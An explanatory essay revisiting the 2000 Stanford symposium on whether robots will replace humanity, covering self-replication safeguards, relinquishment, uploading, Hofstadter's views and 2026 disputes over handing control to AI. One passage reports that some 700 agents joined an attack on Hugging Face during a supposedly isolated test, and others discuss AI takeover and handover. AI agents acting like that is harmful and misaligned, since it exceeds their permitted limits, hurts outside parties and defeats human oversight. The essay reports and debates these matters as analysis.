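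Unlike a living cell, which carries its full instructions in its DNA, the constructors do not contain a description of themselves. Freitas and Merkle say that the constructors need no onboard computing power or data storage. A constructor can copy itself only while the computer dictates the steps, so switching off the signal stops the copying. The book pairs this design with a "vitamin architecture", which controls the materials the machines depend on. Freitas and Merkle believe that together these leave almost no chance of copying outside a very artificial setting.

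Linksvayer saw that if machines obey broadcast signals and their security has flaws, somebody can send them bad instructions. He thought it would be safer to build machines that did one task a set number of times and then "died". A commenter on the science writer David Bradley's blog agreed that broadcast control was far safer, but raised the bigger problem that people could still build replicators that work on their own, as anyone who wants a catastrophe will.

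The design therefore protects against accidents but not malice. In 2000, Joy was inconsistent about which worried him more. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies, only about "crazy people". He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that led to a disaster nobody foresaw. Merkle had a good reply to the fear about businesses, but almost no reply to the fear about murderers.

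### Kurzweil's joke and the audience's votes

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil presented a spoof press release in which Joy gave up developing hardware as well as software, in case either harmed the world. The Integrity Papers attendee laughed with everyone else but thought the joke hurt Joy. It contained a real argument, since Joy's company, Sun, made the kind of computers this research needed. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, made the same argument to him in San Francisco the next year, saying, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory."

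Joy had already told Salon that he was now trying to make computer systems more reliable, which he thought helped defenders more than attackers. Every householder needs a working alarm, whereas a burglar only has to find one house where the alarm is broken. Joy said the progress of faster personal computers was largely beyond his control. Moravec gave a similar reason for not trying to stop the research at all.

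According to the same attendee, Kurzweil conceded about half an hour after the joke that completely unrestrained research was probably naive and that some caution was wise. He was still far from accepting relinquishment, but his position was closer to Joy's than Merkle's was.

It is hard to tell what the audience thought. Salon reported that Joy's call for limits "played well to the crowd" of about 1,000. Davis thought that people forgot his warning as soon as he stopped speaking. According to one recollection, there were three shows of hands. Over two thirds of the room supported more study, and the other two votes drew about half and about a third. More study was closer to Merkle's position than to a ban, though people who feared the technology could vote for it too.

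### Joy's later proposals

In San Francisco in February 2001, Joy repeated his call for an oath and suggested that companies should count the risk of catastrophe as a cost. He also proposed limits on free speech to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Scheinin reports that Joy was willing to forgo gene therapies that might save a child from incurable cancer if the consequences for society were dire. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people really wanted to give up understanding the human genome because of a "speculative theory" about sinister behaviour. Joy's case depends on how likely the catastrophe is, because some patients would certainly lose treatments.

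In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that access to the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should be restricted. The virus had killed about 50 million people. American scientists had reconstructed it, and the government had put its full genome online. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called the publication "extremely foolish". It proposed that scientists publish particular findings and share the full sequence only with colleagues who passed security checks. It also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. No known attack has used the genome. Secrecy can also hinder vaccine development, since the vaccine work of 2020 began from a genome that anyone could download.

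By February 2006, Joy had become an investor. In a talk that month, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he described a $200 million fund for defence against pandemics and biological attacks. He still thought that technology alone could not solve the problem. He wanted to limit access to some information and to make companies insure against the catastrophes they might cause, so that dangerous products became expensive. His firm had also set aside $100 million for green technology based on new materials, and carbon nanotubes were his main example. He had sworn off nanotechnology in 2000, but the small part of the field he feared was self-replication, and nanotubes cannot copy themselves.

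### Bans, delays and safeguards since 2000

Joy thought a breakthrough to self-copying molecular machines was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but nobody has announced one. James Heath, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told him in 2001 that nanobots were "science fiction", and so far Heath's judgement has held up better. In 2011, chemists at New York University got small DNA structures to make copies, but the researchers had to supply the parts and carry out the steps between rounds of copying.

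Biology has come closer to what Joy feared. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them alone. This fit Joy's warning that one person could carry out such an attack, but the scientist had years of training and worked in the kind of well-funded military laboratory that Moravec had thought the most likely source of an engineered disease.

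*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of training. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few finished in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks despite having access to the knowledge, which counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough.

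The best recent example of relinquishment is mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep other bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In December 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called on researchers not to create such organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Adamala and some of the others had been working towards mirror cells.

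This is the kind of voluntary ban Joy wanted, and it was easy to support. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so nobody had a product to lose. They could also draw a clear line that left researchers free to make mirror-image molecules for drugs. It is too early to know whether everyone will respect the ban once making mirror bacteria becomes practical.

AI companies are in a much harder position because they already sell the technology and compete to improve it. Dario Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that his company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and make its models behave as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project (December 2026),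 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Moravec might have expected competition to prevent even this much restraint, but on that estimate a delay at one company gives everyone else very little extra time. Its main value will probably be the safeguards Anthropic builds before training starts.

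## What "replace" and "humanity" would mean

The symposium's title could describe four different futures. Machines might kill people off, or they might outcompete people until hardly anyone could make a living. People might turn into machines, or people and machines might live side by side. The speakers often moved from one future to another without saying so.

Joy feared extinction, but most of what he described would not be replacement. If an engineered germ killed everyone, for example, robots would not take humanity's place. Moravec had described robots outcompeting people in his book *Robot*, in a passage that Joy quoted in *Wired*. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological people could not afford to live. At Stanford, Moravec talked instead about people becoming non-biological, and Kurzweil also expected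 people to merge with their machines.

Kelly expected people and machines to live side by side. Merkle, in effect, did too. According to The Integrity Papers, he promised a machine in every home that would make whatever its owner wanted. It is harder to tell what Holland and Koza expected, because listeners mainly remembered their doubts about the timetable.

### Kelly's answer

Kelly took the title one word at a time, starting from the end. According to his transcript, he gave a sense of scale for "2100" by counting in human generations of 25 years. The earliest cities date from about 8000 BC, so civilisation has lasted about 400 generations, and only four more remained before 2100. In the version he later wrote for The Technium, he added that if people became robots by 2100, humans would have had the shortest lifespan of any species. This confuses civilisation with the species, since *Homo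 sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, or about 12,000 of his generations.

He predicted a "100-year identity crisis" for humanity, in which people would keep asking in newspapers, novels and films what humans are good for. The prediction has held up well so far. In 2023 the New York Times columnist David Brooks wrote that ChatGPT had left him unsure what being human is.

His main argument was about the word "replace". He said one species very rarely replaces another. A new species usually fits in among the existing ones, which is why there are now two million. He attributed extinctions to comets or "internal troubles" rather than to rival species. He thought technologies also rarely replace one another, since people tend to keep the old ones.

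For "robots" he borrowed Moravec's idea of "mind children", intelligent machines seen as humanity's descendants. Parents train their children knowing they will have to let them go, and refusing would be cruel. He said he wanted people to train technology "to be a good citizen" and then accept that they could not always control it, and the audience applauded.

The plan depends on the training working before people give up control. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. Parents can also rely on other adults to restrain a grown child who turns out badly, but nobody knows whether people could restrain a machine much cleverer than they are.

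### How rare is replacement?

Moravec had used biology to argue the opposite. In *Robot* he wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". He gave the example of South America's pouched mammals, saying that northern mammals had eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the continents.

Fossils suggest that Moravec overstated this. The exchange of animals lasted millions of years, and South America's pouched sabre-tooth seems to have died out before the sabre-toothed cats arrived. Some South American animals, including opossums and armadillos, also spread north.

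But Kelly was wrong that only comets and species' own troubles had caused extinctions. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, reported that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and caused 16% on their own. Many of the species that died out lived on islands and faced a new predator or disease rather than a competitor. The brown tree snake, for example, ate nearly all of Guam's native forest birds.

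The arrival of humans is a better comparison for a machine that can outthink people than the arrival of an average new species. The moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first settlers, who hunted them for food and had no intention of replacing them.

The closest case is the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago after sharing Europe with modern humans for several thousand years. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and small population size each contributed. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa inherit about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Modern humans may therefore have both outcompeted and partly absorbed them, so the four futures in the title do not exclude one another.

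Horses did not die out when engines replaced them on farms and in haulage, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. That fall of nearly 90% is little comfort, even if Kelly could say that people still keep horses. People are better protected than horses because they own property and vote, and nobody breeds them for work. That protection lasts only while people control their governments and economies.

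Kelly also took a calculator from his pocket and said that it was smarter than anyone in the room at arithmetic, but that nobody felt threatened by it because it was so "other". He then drew a chart in the air, with people, whales, guppies and hamsters on it and the calculator far off in a corner. He expected people to make or find a million or two more kinds of mind.

The example works only because a calculator does one thing. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) writes that AIs now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". The same language model can write software, translate and tutor, so employers do not need a separate machine for each task. Kelly had a stronger case that machine minds would be strange, although a strange mind can still do a person's job. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*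 (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do.

Kelly partly recognized this. He guessed that technology "wants to do whatever humans do" and called it Kelly's Law. If he was right, people cannot count on finding something to do that machines will not do too. He said people would then be free to do "anything we want to do", but this is true only of people who have an income without working. His final answer, "no way", is much stronger as a prediction that people will still exist in 2100 than as a prediction that machines will not take over what they do.

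### Spiritual machines and aliens

Kurzweil called machines "spiritual" because he expected them to be conscious, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he treated conscious experience as the essence of spirituality. A speaker at the *Information Technology Symposium*, almost certainly Kurzweil, said that machines would claim to be conscious and be intelligent enough to convince many people. The speaker expected some philosophers to object that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters, and compared this to the debate about animals.

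A system's ability to convince people that it is conscious is poor evidence that it is, especially if it learned to write from people who describe their own feelings, because it would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. Some of Kurzweil's readers found more in the word "spiritual" than a theory of consciousness. In Nautilus' *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn says that she read his book a couple of years after dropping out of Bible school and found in it an "incredible vision of transcendence", in which people would use technology to evolve into a new species.

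Kelly used "spiritual" to describe how meeting another mind would affect people. The most spiritual event he could imagine was contact with extraterrestrials, which he said would "rock every established religion". He compared AI with aliens, and this comparison doesn't require the machine to be conscious. When someone asked whether there was a God a mile off in one direction on his chart, he said there absolutely was.

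A listener recalled Joy mentioning a book in which the biologist E. O. Wilson hinted that science could explain all beliefs, including spiritual ones, in physical terms. Joy added, roughly, that the game had changed and religious people just hadn't been told yet.

Drake, known for the Drake equation, described the search for aliens. His equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy people could detect. It multiplies the rate of star formation by several fractions, such as the share of stars with planets, and by how long a civilisation sends out signals. The Integrity Papers attendee remembered a cartoon in which an alien corrected the equation by deleting a factor of 0.2, which made its estimate five times as large. Drake said search technology would have to improve about a thousandfold to monitor the whole sky over a broad range of frequencies.

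Neither main account reports Drake answering the title question, but his equation is relevant to it. Its last factor is how long a civilisation keeps sending signals, whether or not the senders are biological. If machines usually outlast the species that build them, the first signal people detect will probably come from a machine, as the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak has argued. Such a machine would share no history with people, but the language models of 2026 learned from human writing, so meeting them has been less like meeting aliens than Kelly expected.

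### Would a copy be the same person?

Moravec raised uploading as an answer to Joy's fear of engineered disease. In the transcript, he says people could escape biological dangers if they "just become non-biological", and mentions "full downloads" as one way to do it. He also quoted the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's remark that humanity could not stay in its cradle for ever.

Uploading is supposed to let a person survive, while people who leave mind children as their heirs still die.

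The case for uploading rests on the claim that a mind is a pattern that any suitable material can carry. One listener remembered either Kurzweil or Moravec comparing the mind to a pattern in a river, which can last a long time although the water is always changing. It was probably Kurzweil, who used the same image the following year in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The comparison makes sense for a living body, which replaces much of its material over the years without anyone thinking the person has died.

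The pattern that water makes around rocks in a river stays in one place. If an engineer laid the same rocks in another river, a second pattern would form there and the first would continue as before. Similarly, if a machine scans a sleeping woman and builds an exact copy, two people wake up. They cannot both be her, because they are two different people, and the one in the bed has the better claim. Kurzweil accepted this, writing in his essay that if someone copied him and destroyed the original, it would be the end of him, even if nobody else noticed. He also saw that he would apparently survive having his brain replaced a little at a time, though the result would be the same as copying it, and he left this puzzle unsolved.

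The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone has the right connections to one's memories and character, even if that someone is not the same person. On this view an upload could be about as good as ordinary survival. But a person who wants to go on living themselves, and not just to have somebody like them do so, has no reason to accept that conclusion.

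According to the same listener, Moravec went further and suggested that consciousness might be an interpretation of a pattern, so someone who knew what to look for might find it in a rock. If he was right, uploading would be pointless, because rocks would already contain any mind that people wanted to save.

In a passage quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *Imagining our selves in the image of our devices*, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender objects that supporters of mind uploading are inconsistent, because they first reduce people to matter and then imagine them as "utterly disembodied". This isn't quite fair, since an uploaded mind would still need a computer. His objection to leaving out the body is stronger, because nobody knows how much of the body a copy would have to include.

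Ellen Ullman, a programmer who wrote about the symposium in *Harper's* in 2002, also disliked this view of life. Mars Hill Audio sympathised with her but admitted that she had no compelling way to refute it.

If an uploaded copy of a person is not that person, then in a world of uploads, people have died and left very good copies of themselves. Kurzweil's hopeful future would then be closer to the one Joy feared than either man thought.

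### Hofstadter's "we"

Hofstadter, who had opened the day by asking "Who will be 'we' in '93?", had long believed that people are machines and that a computer could in principle think and feel. He did not object to a mind made of silicon, but he wanted a mind to be deep and hard to make.

Chess had already weakened this belief. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. Music disturbed him much more. In Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach*, he describes playing a Chopin-style mazurka in 1995 that a program called EMI had written. The composer David Cope had designed EMI to cut up a composer's works and reassemble the fragments, taking into account how each one fitted its neighbours and where it had appeared in the original. Hofstadter found the mazurka expressive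 and was "truly shaken".

Hofstadter tried EMI on audiences. About a third of listeners usually failed to tell its imitation Bach from real Bach, so audiences as a whole did better than chance. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the computer's work. The vote covered only one pair of pieces and was not a controlled experiment, but the judgement of so many experts is hard to dismiss. Stanford University announced that EMI would feature in the largest of Hofstadter's 1997 symposia, two and a half years before the 2000 symposium.

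Hofstadter thought EMI might show that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed, and he found all three possibilities bleak. He was less afraid of machines defeating people than of their doing it with mechanisms thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain.

Melanie Mitchell, Douglas Hofstadter's former student, said in 2022 that Kurzweil's books had worried Hofstadter enough to organise two conferences, and that he kept saying he did not want the predictions to come true in his children's lifetime. After the Stanford conference, he told the Integrity Papers attendee that he had heard nothing new that brought him closer to the theory he was looking for.

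Hofstadter's essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" appeared in a 2005 volume honouring Holland. He returned to Stanford the next year for the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman intelligence. An attendee wrote in *Is the singularity near?* that his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

In 2007 Hofstadter told *American Scientist* that Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. A year later he told Tal Cohen that he was glad AI had made so little progress, because quick success would have made him lose respect for humanity. These interviews sound more dismissive than he felt. At a private meeting at Google in 2014, he told the engineers he was "terrified" and feared people would become "relics".

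In June 2022 he argued in *The Economist* that neural networks were not conscious, citing absurd answers from GPT-3 as evidence. A year later he had changed his mind about what they could do. He said in a podcast interview that humans might soon be as far beneath AI as cockroaches are beneath humans, and that he thought about it "practically all the time". He told Brooks that AI could now find the essence of a situation by analogy, which he had long considered the core of thinking. He believed that consciousness comes in degrees, so he thought people would have to accept that these systems had some of it.

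He was also surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction. His own theory emphasized "strange loops", in which a system represents itself. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference into modern AI, and that its ability to discuss itself emerged as a by-product. This counts against the idea that strange loops are the key to intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what makes a self, because a model that talks fluently about itself may or may not have one.

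Hofstadter found it harder to call these machines "we" once he thought they understood things, though by his own standards it should have become easier. He had expected the successors to be worthy because they would be as complicated as people, but they came about in a way he thought far too simple.

### The argument of November 2026

Whether machines will take charge has since become a practical question for AI companies. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not good.

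In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes two views that the Stanford title combined. Successionists would accept the end of the human species if something better took its place. Supporters of "handover" want humanity to survive but would let an AI direct its future. Among the people she met in San Francisco, Teslo found successionism rare but support for handover alarmingly common.

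Citing unnamed people, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had suggested that AI might one day distribute economic resources. Anthropic replied that he had often advocated human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

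*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against handing control to AI. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

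His distinction is clear for a single task, such as driving, where a passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go. It is less clear for many tasks together, and a system that distributed economic resources would be governing even if nobody called it that. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But most of the remarks that Axios quoted concern particular jobs, and Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

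Of the four futures, the dispute concerns the one where people and machines live side by side, though not as Kelly imagined. It is about who makes the decisions, and nobody in it proposes killing people or uploading them. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", which is consistent with Kelly's "no way" because people would still be alive. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, thinks people could lose control without any formal handover, because they no longer understood finance, politics or science.

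The panel in 2000 spent little time on this possibility, although Kelly came close to recommending it when he advised raising machines well and letting them go. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that every alternative he knows of is at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place, which Joy would have called relinquishment.
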